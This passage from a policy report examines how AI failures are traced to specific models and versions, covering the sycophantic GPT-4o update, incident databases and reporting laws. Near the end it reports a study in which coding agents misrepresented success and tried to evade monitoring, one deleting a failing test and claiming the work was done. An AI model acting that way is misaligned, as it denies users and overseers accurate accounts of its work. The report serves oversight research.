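| April 28 to about April 29 | A mixture, while OpenAI restored the old version |
| From about April 29 | The earlier version |

Someone investigating a harmful conversation would need its date and, for some dates, a record of which version handled it. The public documentation could not supply that record. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that its release notes had too little information about the changes. The update was one of five major ones since GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI writes system cards for big new launches, so the original card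 contained nothing about this version.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Better update notes would help identify dates and versions, but they could not have included a warning about sycophancy that OpenAI had not measured.

### Which records did the work

The cases differ in who noticed and how quickly, but in each of the three developer cases the decisive records belonged to the developer.

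| Case | Who noticed first | Time taken | Record that identified the system | Part played by an inventory or card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | Reporters | About a month | Press reports; the inventory later identified the vendor | Confirmed NEC and revealed unfinished safeguards |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic | 81 days until the police heard | Anthropic's session log, matched with the site's tip records | None apparent |
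| Claude quality faults | Users | About five weeks until Anthropic published dates | Anthropic's investigation and status page | None apparent |
| GPT-4o update | Some testers, then OpenAI's monitoring and users | About two days after release | OpenAI's usage data and version history | None apparent; release notes were too thin |

In the LAION-5B investigation, published records led investigators more directly to the problem because the dataset's index and a model card contained the facts they needed. Mobile Fortify's entry likewise contained the relevant facts about its safeguards, but it could not have shown whether the app had misidentified anyone.

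### What incident databases record

A few public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from the press. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists its main fields for an incident as the date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed. Those fields do not include the model or its version, so a researcher would have to read the descriptions and the articles behind them to count how often reports identify a version.

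*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) shows that another collection, AIAAIC, has fields for a system's name, purpose, sector and country, so an investigator could look up a faulty product by name. In the AI Incident Database, a search by developer would return failures from all of a company's products. The word "alleged" in that database's fields is a warning that the database takes the names from reports and has not necessarily confirmed them.

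An incident database can omit details that a developer disclosed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers only to "Claude AI models", although Anthropic had identified individual models in its disclosures. Someone using the summary to compile failures of Claude Opus 4.7 would not know to include this incident.

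Coverage also depends on a small number of people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that most incidents involved systems from American companies. A fault in a product that these contributors do not follow could easily be missing from the database, so a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that a product is safe.

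Better editing can fill only some of the gaps in incident reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about causes and the systems' technical details. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about an agent's tools. Researchers can use these databases to sort incidents into broad types and look for trends, but seldom to establish why an agent failed. Developers can collect the missing information about their own systems, but outsiders can use it only if the company shares it.

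### What reporting rules require

Governments have begun to require some AI incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules and accompanying forms and finds little agreement on what an incident is or what a report should contain.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reports are due within 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

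California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

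These definitions would probably not require a report for most of the failures in this section. The Philadelphia tip never reached an investigator, and Claude's weaker answers in 2025 had no known connection to a death or a catastrophe. The GPT-4o update could have met the European definition if it had led to serious harm, but someone would first have had to connect the harm to the update. Reporting therefore depends partly on the tracing that the reports are supposed to support, and companies cannot report failures they have not noticed.

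According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's incident report template asks for the product's ID in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. Once a report is filed, an official could use these details to find the product's database entry and identify the version that failed. The US federal inventories have no comparable link to incident reports.

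Two other proposals would connect incidents to developers' documents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to include system cards, model cards and datasheets in incident reports. The security-incident form in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) has fields for the model version as noted in the model card and for any existing model from which the weights derive. Both proposals would make a good card more valuable. But a reporter who copied GPT-4o's name from its original card would not have distinguished the flattering update from the versions before and after it.

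The OECD's form puts more emphasis on how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several systems were involved. That information would have been useful in the Philadelphia case, where the task and the open internet connection mattered as much as the model. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how a report should describe several interacting systems, and whether a fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. An investigator looking for the cause can count it once, but someone trying to reach everyone affected needs a record of each deployment.

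### Failures that nobody located

Every case report describes a failure that somebody found, so readers cannot tell from a collection of cases how often tracing succeeds. The collection can also make certain records look more common than they are. In an invented example, 100 failures occur in systems with good logs and another 100 in systems without them. Investigators locate 40 of the first group and four of the second, so 91% of the 44 published cases involve good logs. Only half of all the failures occurred in systems with good logs, and investigators located only 22% of the total, but someone who read only the published cases could overestimate both rates.

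The delays are misleading for the same reason. The 81-day delay in Philadelphia ended because Anthropic found the false tip and told the police. If another model submitted a false tip that same week and nobody has noticed it yet, that delay is already longer but does not appear in any account. An average delay calculated from known cases would therefore be too short.

Automated monitoring reduces missed failures but does not eliminate them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only known incidents. People are likely to report an outage or a stream of broken answers, but they may not report a plausible answer that is wrong.

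Researchers can avoid some of this bias by sampling logs instead of waiting for complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and a similar share contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then told its user the conversion was complete. A user who believed this would have had no reason to complain or look up a model card.

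The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own use of coding agents, so the 2% figure may not hold for other companies or other kinds of work. To get a comparable figure for government systems, researchers would need agencies or their vendors to keep the logs and let outsiders read a random sample.
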